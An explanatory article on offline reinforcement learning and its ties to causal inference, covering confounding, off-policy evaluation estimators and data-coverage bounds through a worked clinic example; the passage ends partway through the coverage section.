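# Offline reinforcement learning and its connections with causal inference, distributional robustness and invariance

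## What is offline reinforcement learning, and in what sense does it ask "what if"?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to make a series of decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. The record might hold patients' treatment histories, a recommender system's logs or a robot's movements. The algorithm can process the record any number of times, but it cannot try anything out before someone uses the finished decision rule. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning or fully off-policy reinforcement learning.

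Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is easy in a simulator but can be dangerous elsewhere. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that in medicine, education and online services, people are part of the environment the algorithm acts on. Accurate simulators of human biology or psychology are hard to build, and an algorithm that experiments on real people can do harm, especially early on. Collecting logs of normal operation avoids this risk because it doesn't change any decisions. But the logs contain only the results of decisions that were actually made, and a better rule must lead to different decisions in at least some cases.

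Causal inference, the study of how to estimate the effects of actions, addresses what would happen under different decisions. Two related fields deal with data that differ from the conditions of use. Distributional robustness optimizes for the worst of many plausible data distributions, and invariance looks for relationships that hold across different settings.

### States, actions and values

In a simple example, a clinic sees patients with a chronic illness once a month. The *state* s is what the doctor records at a visit, here only whether the illness is mild or severe. The *action* a is to prescribe a drug or not. The *transition* T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each state s′ next month, given the current state and action. The drug raises the chance of mild illness next month from 40% to 50% if the illness is now severe, and from 80% to 90% if it is now mild. The *reward* r at each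 step is 1 if the illness is mild at the next visit and 0 otherwise. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the example is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory τ of states and actions with probability

p(τ) = d₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

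where d₀ is the distribution of first states. The aim is a policy with a high expected return J(π), the expected sum of rewards in which the reward at step t has weight γᵗ, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s onwards. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the first action is a and the policy chooses every later action. The Bellman equation relates the two by setting Q(s, a) equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. For the policy that always prescribes the drug, with γ = 0.5 to keep the arithmetic short, V is 1.75 for a mild patient and 1.25 for a severe one. Withholding the drug from a severe patient once gives Q = 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 1.25) = 1.125. This lowers the expected return by 0.125, of which 0.1 is lost in the current month and 0.025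 later.

A policy also affects how often each state occurs. Its *visit frequency* is the share of time steps spent in each state, or in each state-action pair, under that policy. In the long run, patients in this clinic are in the severe state one month in three if the clinic never prescribes, and one month in six if it always does. Data collected under one policy therefore over-represent some states and under-represent others compared with what would occur under a different policy.

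### Why a fixed log is harder than a growing one

In online reinforcement learning, the current policy collects data, the algorithm uses it to improve the policy, and the improved policy collects more. Off-policy methods also reuse data from earlier policies, which they keep in a buffer that each new policy adds to. In offline reinforcement learning, the buffer is fixed after a behavior policy, often unknown, has filled it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in their influential tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a standard off-policy algorithm can be used offline by setting the number of newly collected steps to zero. The converted algorithm may perform very badly, however.

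A case with one decision and two actions shows why. Suppose the log contains 1,000 trials of action A, of which 600 succeeded, and four trials of action B, of which three succeeded. B's true success rate is 50%, but its estimated rate is 75%, so an algorithm that maximizes estimated value picks B. Four trials at 50% give three or more successes 31% of the time, and with ten such actions, at least one will look that good in about 98% of logs. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favors actions whose values are overestimated, and the errors are largest for the actions with the least data. Online, the policy would choose B again, and after about six more trials at the true rate, B's average would fall to A's 60%, but an offline algorithm has no further trials to correct the mistake. One family of remedies, pessimism, ranks policies by a lower bound on their value instead of the best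 estimate.

The error spreads over many steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, fits Q(s, a) to a target made of the observed reward plus γ times the largest estimated Q at the next state. Levine and colleagues explain that every state in this calculation comes from the log, but the maximizing action may not, and the estimate for an action absent from the log is an extrapolation. An inflated value at one state then enters the target for the states before it, and such errors accumulate over repeated rounds of fitting.

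In a 2019 experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a conventional algorithm offline on a simulated running robot. The return rose and then fell sharply during training. Larger datasets generally did not prevent the fall, so it differs from ordinary overfitting. But conventional methods can do very well if the behavior policy chose its actions uniformly at random, because then no action is missing from the data. One robotics project trained an effective grasping policy on about 500,000 logged attempts, though some further online practice still improved it considerably.

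### A warning from imitation

Levine and colleagues illustrate the danger of distribution shift with a problem that ought to be easier, in which every state in the log is labelled with the best action and the algorithm only has to copy the labels. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy makes a mistake on states drawn from the same distribution as the log, and H the number of steps. The best general bound on the expected number of mistakes then grows as H²ε. At each step, the policy has a chance of about ε of making a mistake that leads to unfamiliar states, where the error rate ε no longer applies and it may keep making mistakes for up to H steps. If the labels instead cover the states that the learned policy itself visits, the bound grows as Hε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, H²ε is 10 mistakes and Hε is 0.1.

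Both results come from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy reaches, adds these labels to the data and retrains. For costs other than a count of mistakes, their linear bound has an extra factor u, the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's cost from that point on. This factor is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be of order H if a mistake is irreparable, and then the advantage over plain copying disappears.

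*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) revisited the comparison for copying with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the copy for giving low probability to the expert's actions. The analysis controls the copy's behavior over whole trajectories rather than step by step. If the expert is deterministic, and the policy class contains the expert and shares its parameters across time steps, the copy's shortfall in return grows only linearly in H, even though learning is purely offline. Without further assumptions on the policy class, access to the expert during learning can't improve on that. Growth is still quadratic in the worst case for experts who randomize, and for policies with separate parameters at every step.

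When actions are continuous, such as the torque of a motor, the error in imitation learning can grow much faster than quadratically with the horizon. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives an example in which the error grows exponentially even though the system is stable. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage avoid the problem.

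So H²ε is a worst case under one way of analyzing imitation, and Levine and colleagues called the example somewhat orthogonal to their subject. Still, a policy whose actions affect its later inputs can reach states where its training data offer no guarantee, and how much its performance suffers depends on the expert, the loss function and the kind of action.

### Observing an action and setting it

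A second difficulty, separate from rare states, is that the effect of changing how actions are chosen can't in general be worked out from frequencies in a log. Asking how well a new policy would do means asking about such a change. The question is usually expressed with a structural causal model, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) applies to the whole field. Such a model consists of background variables, which are determined outside the model and vary at random; a probability distribution over them; the variables inside the model; and a function for each inside variable that computes it from its direct causes and the background variables. A causal diagram draws an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

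For a patient's first visit to the clinic, three variables are enough: severity S, drug A and outcome Y, where Y = 1 means mild next month. The diagram has the arrows S → A, S → Y and A → Y. The function that produces A is the behavior policy, that is, the doctors' habits. Suppose that half of 1,000 new patients arrive severe, and that doctors prescribe the drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. With the success rates given earlier, the log looks like this:

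| Severity | Drug | Patients | Mild next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Severe | No | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Mild | No | 400 | 320 (80%) |

Of the 500 patients who received the drug, 290 had mild illness a month later, so P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = 0.58. Of the 500 who did not receive it, 360 had mild illness, so P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 0.72. These probabilities describe the two groups that resulted from doctors choosing whom to treat.

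The intervention do(A = 1) replaces the doctors' function in the model with the constant A = 1 and leaves everything else unchanged. All patients now get the drug. The success rate is 50% in the severe half and 90% in the mild half, so P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.70. The same calculation without the drug gives P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.60. The drug raises the success rate by ten percentage points in both groups, yet in the raw comparison the treated patients' rate is fourteen points lower. Levine and colleagues warn that a naive algorithm could make this mistake with medical records and conclude that drugs cause death, because doctors rarely prescribe them to healthy people.

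An intervention can also set a variable by a rule instead of fixing it to a constant. If do(π) denotes replacing the behavior policy with a target policy π, then the value J(π) is the expected return in the altered model. The "what if" question in offline reinforcement learning is therefore what would happen if a different rule made the decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguish such questions about *doing* from questions about *seeing* (what the log shows) and about *imagining*. Strict counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case that has already been observed, belong to imagining. Levine and colleagues mostly use "counterfactual queries" to mean questions about doing.

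If the clinic's log includes severity, the state contains it, and an algorithm that compares actions within each state finds the ten-point benefit. If the log omits severity, the algorithm can only compare the overall figures, 58% and 72%. Data from a million more patients would make that comparison more precise but would not correct it.

The same can happen over many steps. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a toy inventory problem with binary variables, in which an unrecorded operating error influences the manager's order, the day's profit and the next day's stock. In the log, the average profit is 0.1 a day for every combination of stock and order. A rule that sets the order from the stock level alone earns 0.82 a day. The transitions differ too. If the stock is low and the manager orders nothing, the probability that the next day's stock is high is 0.1 in the log, but 0.82 if someone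 sets the order to zero. A Markov decision process fitted to this log would therefore have the wrong profits and transition probabilities for planning.

### Three reasons why a log can mislead

People use "distribution shift" for several things, and the formula for the probability of a trajectory helps to tell them apart.

If the new policy acts differently from the old one, the factors π(a | s) change while d₀ and T stay the same. The log still describes the right clinic, but it may contain few or no examples of the actions the new policy will take and the patient states it will encounter. Records from doctors who treat patients differently would help. A larger log would also help, provided that every relevant action has some probability of appearing in it.

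A hidden confounder is something nobody recorded that affected both the logged actions and the outcome. When there is one, the frequency of the next state given s and a in the log does not match T, the probability of the next state when we intervene to choose a. Collecting more data of the same kind does not correct the mismatch. Assigning treatments at random would remove the problem, because the assignment would not depend on the patient's condition.

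Finally, the environment may have changed. A new strain of the illness changes T, and a move to a hospital with older patients changes d₀. Even a perfect randomized trial at the old hospital is not enough to determine how well a policy will do at the new one.

One log can have more than one of these problems at once. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors give one treatment to every patient above a certain age and the alternative to everyone younger, and younger patients are also more likely to recover. For one value of the free parameter in their model, the older patients' treatment has a recovery rate of 0% in the log but would have 40% if everyone received it. The alternative has 37.5% in the log but would have 30% if everyone received it. Age is a hidden confounder if the log omits it, but recording it would not be enough, because no younger patient ever received the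 better treatment.

Levine and colleagues used "shift" mainly to mean the difference between the learned policy and the behavior policy. In their closing discussion, they described offline reinforcement learning as, at its core, a problem of counterfactual inference, which means using the results of one set of decisions to infer the consequences of another. They suggested, without offering a supporting theorem, that techniques from causal inference, distributional robustness and invariance, along with uncertainty estimation and density estimation, might be useful in offline algorithms.

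The hypothesis is attractive because each of the three fields addresses at least one way in which logs can mislead. But it is easy to overrate, because the word "shift" is used for problems that need different remedies. Making a policy robust to a change of hospital does not make up for logs that omit how ill the patients were, and an unbiased estimate of a drug's effect in one hospital may not hold in the next. Whether a tool built for one of these problems also works for another is a mathematical question that depends on the tool's assumptions.

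## When do logged data determine how well a new policy would do?

Off-policy evaluation estimates a target policy's value from data collected under a behavior policy. It is treatment-effect estimation extended over time, where the treatment is the target policy and the effect is the change in expected return when it replaces the behavior policy. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) calls the two problems equivalent under the usual causal assumptions.

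A causal quantity is *identified* if the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. We need to know whether a quantity is identified before asking how precise an estimate of it is.

### Treatment rules that respond to the patient

Much of the theory comes from medical statistics. Its central result is the g-formula. *A Law of Iterated Expectation Primer for Causal Inference* (Naimi, Nabi and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to a 1986 paper by the epidemiologist James Robins. In 2003 the statistician Susan Murphy used related ideas to look for the best treatment rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the case that motivated her, a home-visiting program within Fast Track, a randomized trial that aimed to prevent conduct disorders in children. At the end of each semester, a counselor answered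 six questions about parenting and family functioning. The total score determined the number of home visits the next semester, and families with lower scores got more.

Statisticians call such a rule a *dynamic treatment regime*. In reinforcement learning it is a policy, the family's record so far is the state, and the number of visits is the action. The *propensity* is the probability that the behavior policy chooses an action, given the record.

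Families with many visits had lower scores to begin with, so a direct comparison could make the visits look harmful. Ordinary adjustment for the scores doesn't solve the problem, because a second-grade score is partly a result of first-grade visits. Comparing only families with equal later scores removes the effect that earlier visits had by raising those scores, but ignoring the later scores leaves the later visits confounded. A valid method has to use each score to adjust for the visits after it, while still counting the effect of earlier visits on that score.

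### Three conditions

Let Y(a) be the *potential outcome*, the outcome a patient would have if someone set the treatment to a. The log contains only one potential outcome per patient. Three conditions together let us work out the average of the unobserved ones.

| Condition | For patients | In a Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A patient who received a has the recorded outcome Y(a) | Action a leads to the same rewards and next states whether the old policy or the new one chose it |
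| No hidden confounders at any step | Among patients with the same record, the doctor's choice is unrelated to how they would fare under each treatment | The behavior policy chooses from the recorded state, plus chance unrelated to what follows |
| Overlap | Similar patients in the log had some probability of every treatment that the new rule would give | The log can contain every state-action pair that the new policy would visit |

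Consistency can fail if "the drug" means one dose in the log and another under the new policy, or if treating one patient affects another, as with a vaccine. The condition on confounders is also called sequential exchangeability or sequential ignorability. Overlap is also called coverage, and much research examines how much of it an algorithm needs.

Logged data can satisfy the Markov assumption, that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state, and still be confounded. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises researchers not to treat the assumption as proof that they have dealt with confounding. Suppose a brief, unrecorded infection strikes some patients independently each month and affects both the prescription and the next month's illness. The recorded states and actions then form a Markov process, so no test of the Markov property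 will reveal the confounding. But the transition frequencies in the log are wrong for planning, as in the earlier inventory problem.

An analyst can check only one of the three conditions, overlap, against the log, and only roughly if there are many possible histories. Judging the other two requires knowing how the data arose. The condition about confounders is safest to assume when a computer program chose the logged actions at random, with probabilities that depended only on recorded inputs.

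### Weighting by recorded severity

We return to the clinic's first visit, but change one number so that the drug helps severe patients more than mild ones. Without the drug, severe patients now have a 30% chance of mild illness next month instead of 40%. We count mild illness next month as a recovery. As before, half of 1,000 new patients are severe, and doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones.

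| Severity | Drug | Patients | Recovered | Weight | Weighted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 400 | 200 (50%) | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 250 |
| Severe | No | 100 | 30 (30%) | 1/0.2 = 5 | 150 |
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 90 (90%) | 1/0.2 = 5 | 450 |
| Mild | No | 400 | 320 (80%) | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 400 |

The raw recovery rate is 0.58 among treated patients (290 of 500) and 0.70 among untreated ones (350 of 500). *Inverse propensity weighting* corrects the comparison by counting each patient 1/p times, where p is the probability that a patient of that severity received the treatment they did. The 100 treated mild patients represent all 500 mild patients, so each counts five times. If everyone received the drug, the estimated recovery rate would be (250 + 450)/1,000 = 0.70, and if nobody did, it would be (150 + 400)/1,000 = 0.55. The drug raises the recovery rate by 15 points, although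 the raw rate is 12 points lower among treated patients.

The same method works for any target policy π. If b(a | s) is the behavior policy, each patient gets the weight ρ = π(a | s)/b(a | s), and the value of π is the average of ρY over the log. For example, the clinic never followed a policy of treating only severe patients, but its log still determines how well that policy would do. Treated severe patients and untreated mild ones get a weight of 1.25, and everyone else gets zero, so the policy's value is (250 + 400)/1,000 = 0.65.

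Writing out the average shows why the weights work:

E_b[ρY] = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ b(a | s) · [π(a | s)/b(a | s)] · E[Y | s, a] = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a | s) E[Y | s, a]

Overlap prevents division by zero for any action π might take, and the behavior policy cancels. The right-hand side is then the g-formula for a single decision.

### From the g-formula to the Bellman equation

The g-formula can also be derived without weights. For a treatment a that everyone receives, Naimi and colleagues set out three steps:

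E[Y(a)] = Σₛ P(s) E[Y(a) | s]
= Σₛ P(s) E[Y(a) | s, A = a]
= Σₛ P(s) E[Y | s, A = a]

The first line averages over severity and is true of any probability distribution. The second line holds because there are no hidden confounders, which means that treated patients within a severity group have the same prospects as the rest. By consistency, the third line replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one. Overlap guarantees that each group contains treated patients from whom to estimate the last term. In the clinic, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, the same as with weighting.

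Naimi and colleagues apply the formula to records of 4,901 women who had surgery for breast cancer, some of whom took the drug tamoxifen. Women whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes were more likely to take the drug (62%, against 46% of the others) and more likely to have a recurrence. The raw recurrence rates are almost identical, at 18.2% with the drug and 18.0% without. Standardizing by lymph-node status gives 16.5% with the drug and 19.8% without, or about 33 fewer recurrences per 1,000 women. This difference is the drug's effect only if lymph-node status was the sole confounder.

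For decisions over time, the g-formula runs the log's one-step transition frequencies forward while the target policy sets the actions. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) writes it as a product of these one-step probabilities for a fixed sequence of treatments. For a general policy it becomes

J(π) = Σ_τ d₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | h₀) · P(s₁ | h₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · P(s₂ | h₁, a₁) · … · G(τ)

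where hₜ is the recorded history up to state sₜ, P is the conditional frequency in the log, and G(τ) is the trajectory's discounted sum of rewards. It is the trajectory formula given earlier, with the old policy's factors replaced and the transitions read off the log.

Summing over every trajectory soon becomes impossible, but the same number can be computed backward. *Targeted Learning with Daily EHR Data* (2017), which deals with electronic health records, does this by taking one conditional average after another, starting at the last step. In the notation of reinforcement learning, each round is

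Qₜ(hₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + γVₜ₊₁(hₜ₊₁) | hₜ, aₜ], Vₜ(hₜ) = Σₐ π(a | hₜ) Qₜ(hₜ, a)

with V set to zero after the last step.

Suppose that the clinic treats everyone at two monthly visits and cares only about illness at the end. Suppose also that next month's illness depends only on this month's illness and treatment. At the second visit, a mild patient has a 0.9 chance of ending up mild, and a severe patient has a 0.5 chance. At the first visit, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 for a mild patient and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 for a severe one. Half of the patients start severe, so the policy's value is 0.78.

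In the log, 64% of patients are mild at the second visit. Averaging over the logged mix of mild and severe patients gives 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.756. This is the correct value for a policy in which doctors make their usual choices at the first visit and treat everyone at the second. The g-formula gives a higher figure for treating everyone at both visits, because treating everyone at the first leaves fewer patients severe at the second.

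In a Markov decision process, the state can replace the history, and the backward calculation becomes the Bellman equation. As Rawat explains, Murphy's method for finding the best regime replaces the average over π with a maximum over actions, which gives the recursion behind Q-learning, with the full history as the state. The conditions still matter because the Bellman equation has a solution even when they fail, and if the log is confounded, that solution is not the value of any policy someone could carry out.

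Causal researchers now also use methods from reinforcement learning. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) considers how to estimate a long-term effect from a randomized experiment with only short-term data. If the transition probabilities stay the same after the data end, the Bellman equation determines the long-run value of each arm, and the effect is the average difference between the two values. Setting γ = 0 reduces this to an ordinary regression of outcomes on treatment and patient characteristics.

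### Why one correct component is enough

Weighting requires the propensities, which analysts often have to estimate. The g-formula requires a model of outcomes, which may be wrong. The *doubly robust* estimator uses both, and it converges to the right answer if either one is correct. For a single decision, it is the average over the log of

V̂(s) + ρ̂ · (Y − Q̂(s, a)), where V̂(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q̂(s, a)

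Here Q̂ is the estimated mean outcome and ρ̂ is the estimated weight. The first term is the model's prediction for the target policy, and the second corrects it using the weighted prediction errors in the logged data.

If Q̂ is correct, the errors average to zero within every group of patients with the same severity and treatment, so the correction is zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, the average of ρ̂Q̂(s, a) equals the average of V̂(s), because reweighting makes the mix of actions in the data match the new policy's. The two model terms then cancel, however inaccurate Q̂ is, and only the weighted average of Y remains.

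The clinic example illustrates each case for the policy of treating everyone. Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts 0.58 for every treated patient. Treated severe patients then have 32 fewer recoveries than predicted, and treated mild patients have 32 more. With the correct weights of 1.25 for severe patients and 5 for mild ones, the correction is (−32 × 1.25 + 32 × 5)/1,000 = 0.12, which brings the estimate to the correct 0.70. Now suppose the model is right, but the analyst assumes that doctors treated everyone with probability one half, so each treated patient has a weight of 2. The prediction errors in each group sum to zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 0.70. With both mistakes, the correction is (−32 × 2 + 32 × 2)/1,000 = 0, and the estimate stays at the confounded 0.58.

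In general, the bias of the combined estimate is the average of (ρ̂ − ρ)(Q − Q̂) over the logged data, where ρ and Q are the true weight and mean outcome, and ρ̂ and Q̂ are their estimates. Because the two errors multiply, the combined estimate can be accurate even when neither ρ̂ nor Q̂ is very good.

Rawat tested part of this property in a simulation with a single decision, 1,000 logged samples and 20 repetitions. The weights were correct, but the outcome model left out the interaction that made the treatment's effect differ between individuals. The bias was −0.072 for the model alone and 0.002 for the doubly robust estimate. The doubly robust estimate had a typical error of 0.076, against 0.093 for the model and 0.099 for weighting. When the model was correct, it did slightly better alone than the doubly robust estimate did (0.056 against 0.065), because the correction added only noise.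 The simulation didn't test wrong weights with a correct model.

Double robustness protects against estimation errors but not against a failure of identification. If the clinic's log omitted severity, weighting, modeling and their combination would all give the same estimates, 0.58 and 0.70. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends using agreement between estimators only as a diagnostic, because the estimators share assumptions that may be false.

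### Weights that multiply over time

Over many steps, the weight for a trajectory is the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The first-state distribution and the transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, which leaves

ρ(τ) = [π(a₀ | h₀)/b(a₀ | h₀)] · [π(a₁ | h₁)/b(a₁ | h₁)] · …

The average of ρ(τ)G(τ) over the log is then an unbiased estimate of J(π), and it requires no model of the environment. Reinforcement learning researchers call this importance sampling. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) proves the identity, assuming there are no hidden confounders at any step.

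Multiplying probability ratios over many steps can produce extreme weights. Suppose the behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the target policy is deterministic. A logged trajectory matches the target policy at every step with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching trajectory has a weight of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and every other trajectory has a weight of zero. A log of 1,000 trajectories has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing even one match. The estimate is therefore nearly always zero, and when there is one match, it is more than a thousand times that trajectory's return. The estimator is still unbiased, because that requires only that the errors average to zero.

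Some simple changes help a little. The reward at a given step can't depend on later actions, so its weight needs only the ratios up to that step. In the coin-flip example, the reward for the fifth action then has a maximum weight of 32, but the reward for the twentieth still has a maximum of 2²⁰. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories also reduces the variance, but it introduces some bias and can't make up for a lack of matching trajectories.

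A bigger improvement comes from ignoring how a patient reached their present state. To estimate the average reward at step 20, we only need to know how often the new policy would produce each state and action at that step, compared with the behavior policy. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, weight each logged step by a ratio of long-run visit frequencies, which they estimate from the behavior policy's trajectories alone.

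In the clinic, suppose the behavior policy treats each patient with probability 0.5 and the target policy treats everyone. In the long run, patients are in the mild state 83% of the time under the target policy and 73% under the behavior policy. The weight for a treated mild patient is therefore 0.833/(0.727 × 0.5), or about 2.3, and for a treated severe patient it is about 1.2. If new patients are half mild and half severe, as in the clinic, no weight exceeds 2.3 in any month, however long treatment lasts.

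Kallus and Uehara proved that the difference between the two kinds of weight is fundamental. They derived the smallest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve, with and without the Markov assumption. Without the assumption, this limit generally grows exponentially with the number of steps, provided that the two policies don't become ever more alike and outcomes remain uncertain. If the Markov assumption holds and rewards and visit ratios are bounded, the limit grows at most with the square of the number of steps. Knowing the behavior policy exactly doesn't lower either limit.

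Their estimator, *double reinforcement learning*, reaches the lower limit under suitable conditions. For a fixed number of steps without discounting, it averages over trajectories

V̂₀(s₀) + Σₜ ŵₜ(sₜ, aₜ) · [rₜ + V̂ₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂ₜ(sₜ, aₜ)]

where ŵₜ is the estimated ratio of visit frequencies at step t. The bracket is the error in the Bellman equation for one logged transition. If Q̂ is correct, this error averages zero for every state and action, so the weights are harmless. If the visit ratios are correct, each weighted term has the average that it would have under the target policy. The averages of V̂ₜ and Q̂ₜ are then equal at every step, so they cancel along the sum and leave only the rewards. To avoid judging a fit by the data that produced it, Kallus and Uehara split the log and apply each Q̂ and ŵ only to trajectories that played no part in fitting it. It is enough for each component's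 error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) in a log of n trajectories, much more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2), because the errors multiply.

Visit ratios have to be learned, even in a log with randomized actions, where the product weights are known exactly. The estimator also assumes that the state captures everything relevant about the past. Adding more of the patient's record to the state makes this assumption safer and hidden confounding less likely, but it also makes estimation harder. Kallus and Uehara show that if the state includes the whole history, the visit ratio equals the product weight and the exponential growth returns.

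### Fitting the Bellman equation without bias

Double reinforcement learning needs an estimate of Q. The obvious way to fit one, minimizing the squared error in the Bellman equation over the logged transitions, can give wrong values even if the log has no hidden confounders. Suppose that state X leads to Y or Z with equal probability and no reward, after which Y gives a reward of 1, Z gives 0 and the process ends. With γ = 1, the true values are 0.5 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z, but the squared error over many such transitions is smallest with values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. The fit pulls the values of Y and Z toward each other because this reduces the part of the error that comes from the random transition out of X.

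Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation*, explain the bias as a form of confounding. Rearranged as a regression, the Bellman equation for one logged transition is

r = [Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)] + noise

where a′ is an action drawn from the target policy at s′. The input to the regression includes the next state s′. The noise includes the difference between γQ(s′, a′) and its average given s and a, so it depends on s′ too. Ordinary least squares assumes that inputs and noise are uncorrelated, and here they aren't.

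Economists' standard remedy for this is an *instrumental variable*. To estimate how price affects demand when other influences move both, they use something like a change in suppliers' costs, which shifts the price but is unrelated to the other influences on demand. In the Bellman regression, the instrument is the current state-action pair (s, a). It helps to predict s′, and the noise averages zero given s and a by construction. The method requires the errors to average zero among transitions that start from the same state and action, instead of making squared errors small. In the example, this gives exactly 1 for Y, 0 for Z and 0.5 for X.

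The idea dates from 1996, when Bradtke and Barto used two-stage least squares, the most common instrumental-variable method, to derive least-squares temporal differences, an algorithm for values that are linear in known features. *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (2020) extended the idea to neural networks and proved that the instrumental-variable problem has the same solution as minimizing the squared Bellman error computed with the true average over next states. The naive method fails to estimate this error.

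Fitted Q evaluation, a common offline method, and deep Q-networks, which learned to play video games, both hold the estimate of Q(s′, a′) fixed during each round of fitting and treat it as part of the target. By the same analysis, the regression is then no longer confounded, because the next state is no longer an input.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on a row of 100 states with a single action, which moved one state to the right half the time and otherwise stayed put. With 100,000 transitions, least-squares temporal differences (the instrumental-variable method) and fitted Q evaluation both matched the true values, while the naive method was heavily biased. Fitted Q evaluation took many rounds because each round carries information about rewards back only one step. When they shrank the dataset or shifted it away from the states that the policy visits, the instrumental-variable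 method lost its advantage. On harder tasks, its best modern version performed about as well as fitted Q evaluation. When the target policy was far from the behavior policy, distribution shift and poorly fitting models added further errors, and the naive method became competitive with the others and more stable.

The confounding in this regression comes from how its equation is arranged, and all the variables in the equation are recorded. If doctors acted on something unrecorded, the noise would still average zero given the recorded state and action, and the method would converge to a Q-function that describes the logged data but not the effect of setting the action. To address hidden confounders, an instrument must be a source of variation in the actions that is unrelated to the unrecorded cause.

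## How much of the state and action space must the data cover?

In 2020, Levine and colleagues knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy from offline learning. Theorists had already proved guarantees for particular algorithms, but these required data on everything any candidate policy might do, which few real logs contain. Later work showed that data on one good policy can be enough, and that good coverage doesn't help in some problems.

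With a finite log, overlap alone is not enough. It also matters how often each relevant state-action pair appears.

### Measuring coverage

The usual measure is the *concentrability coefficient* of a policy π,

C_π = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a)/d_D(s, a)

where d_π is the policy's visit frequency and d_D is the share of the log with state s and action a. In discounted problems, later steps count for less in d_π. The coefficient assumes that the environment hasn't changed since someone collected the data.

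Suppose that the clinic's doctors go on treating 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. With the transition probabilities from the weighting example, the long-run log consists of 57.5% untreated mild patients, 14.4% treated mild, 22.5% treated severe and 5.6% untreated severe. Four simple policies compare with it as follows:

| Policy | Mild in the long run | C_π | Pair with the largest ratio |
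|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 83% | 5.8 | Treated mild |
| Treat only mild patients | 75% | 5.2 | Treated mild |
| Treat only severe patients | 71% | 1.3 | Treated severe |
| Treat nobody | 60% | 7.1 | Untreated severe |

*All-policy coverage* means that C_π is small for every policy the algorithm might consider, so the relevant number here is 7.1. *Single-policy coverage*, or partial coverage, requires a small C_π only for one good policy. The best policy here is to treat everyone, and its C_π is 5.8.

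The difference is minor with two states but can be enormous with many. Consider 20 successive choices between two actions, where each sequence of choices leads to a different state. There are 2²⁰ sequences, so however the data were collected, some sequence appears in at most one trajectory in a million, and the policy that follows it has a coefficient of at least a million. But if one logged trajectory in ten follows the best sequence, the coefficient for the best policy is at most 10.

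The coefficient matters because it converts errors on the log into errors for the new policy. Let f be an estimate of the Q-function of π. Its *Bellman error* at a state-action pair is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation for π when f takes the place of Q. Jiang and Xie show that the error in the estimated value of π is exactly the average Bellman error over the pairs that π visits, divided by 1 − γ. The log only gives us control over the average squared error on logged pairs. Since no pair is more than C_π times as common under π as in the log, the average squared error under π is at most C_π times as large. Taking the square root leads to a bound of the form

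|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant · V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C_π · log(|F|/δ)/n)

where Ĵ(π) is the estimate, V_max is the largest possible return, F is a finite set of candidate Q-functions, n is the number of logged transitions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For equal accuracy, n has to grow in proportion to C_π. By this bound, evaluating the policy of treating nobody takes between five and six times as much data as evaluating the policy of treating only severe patients.

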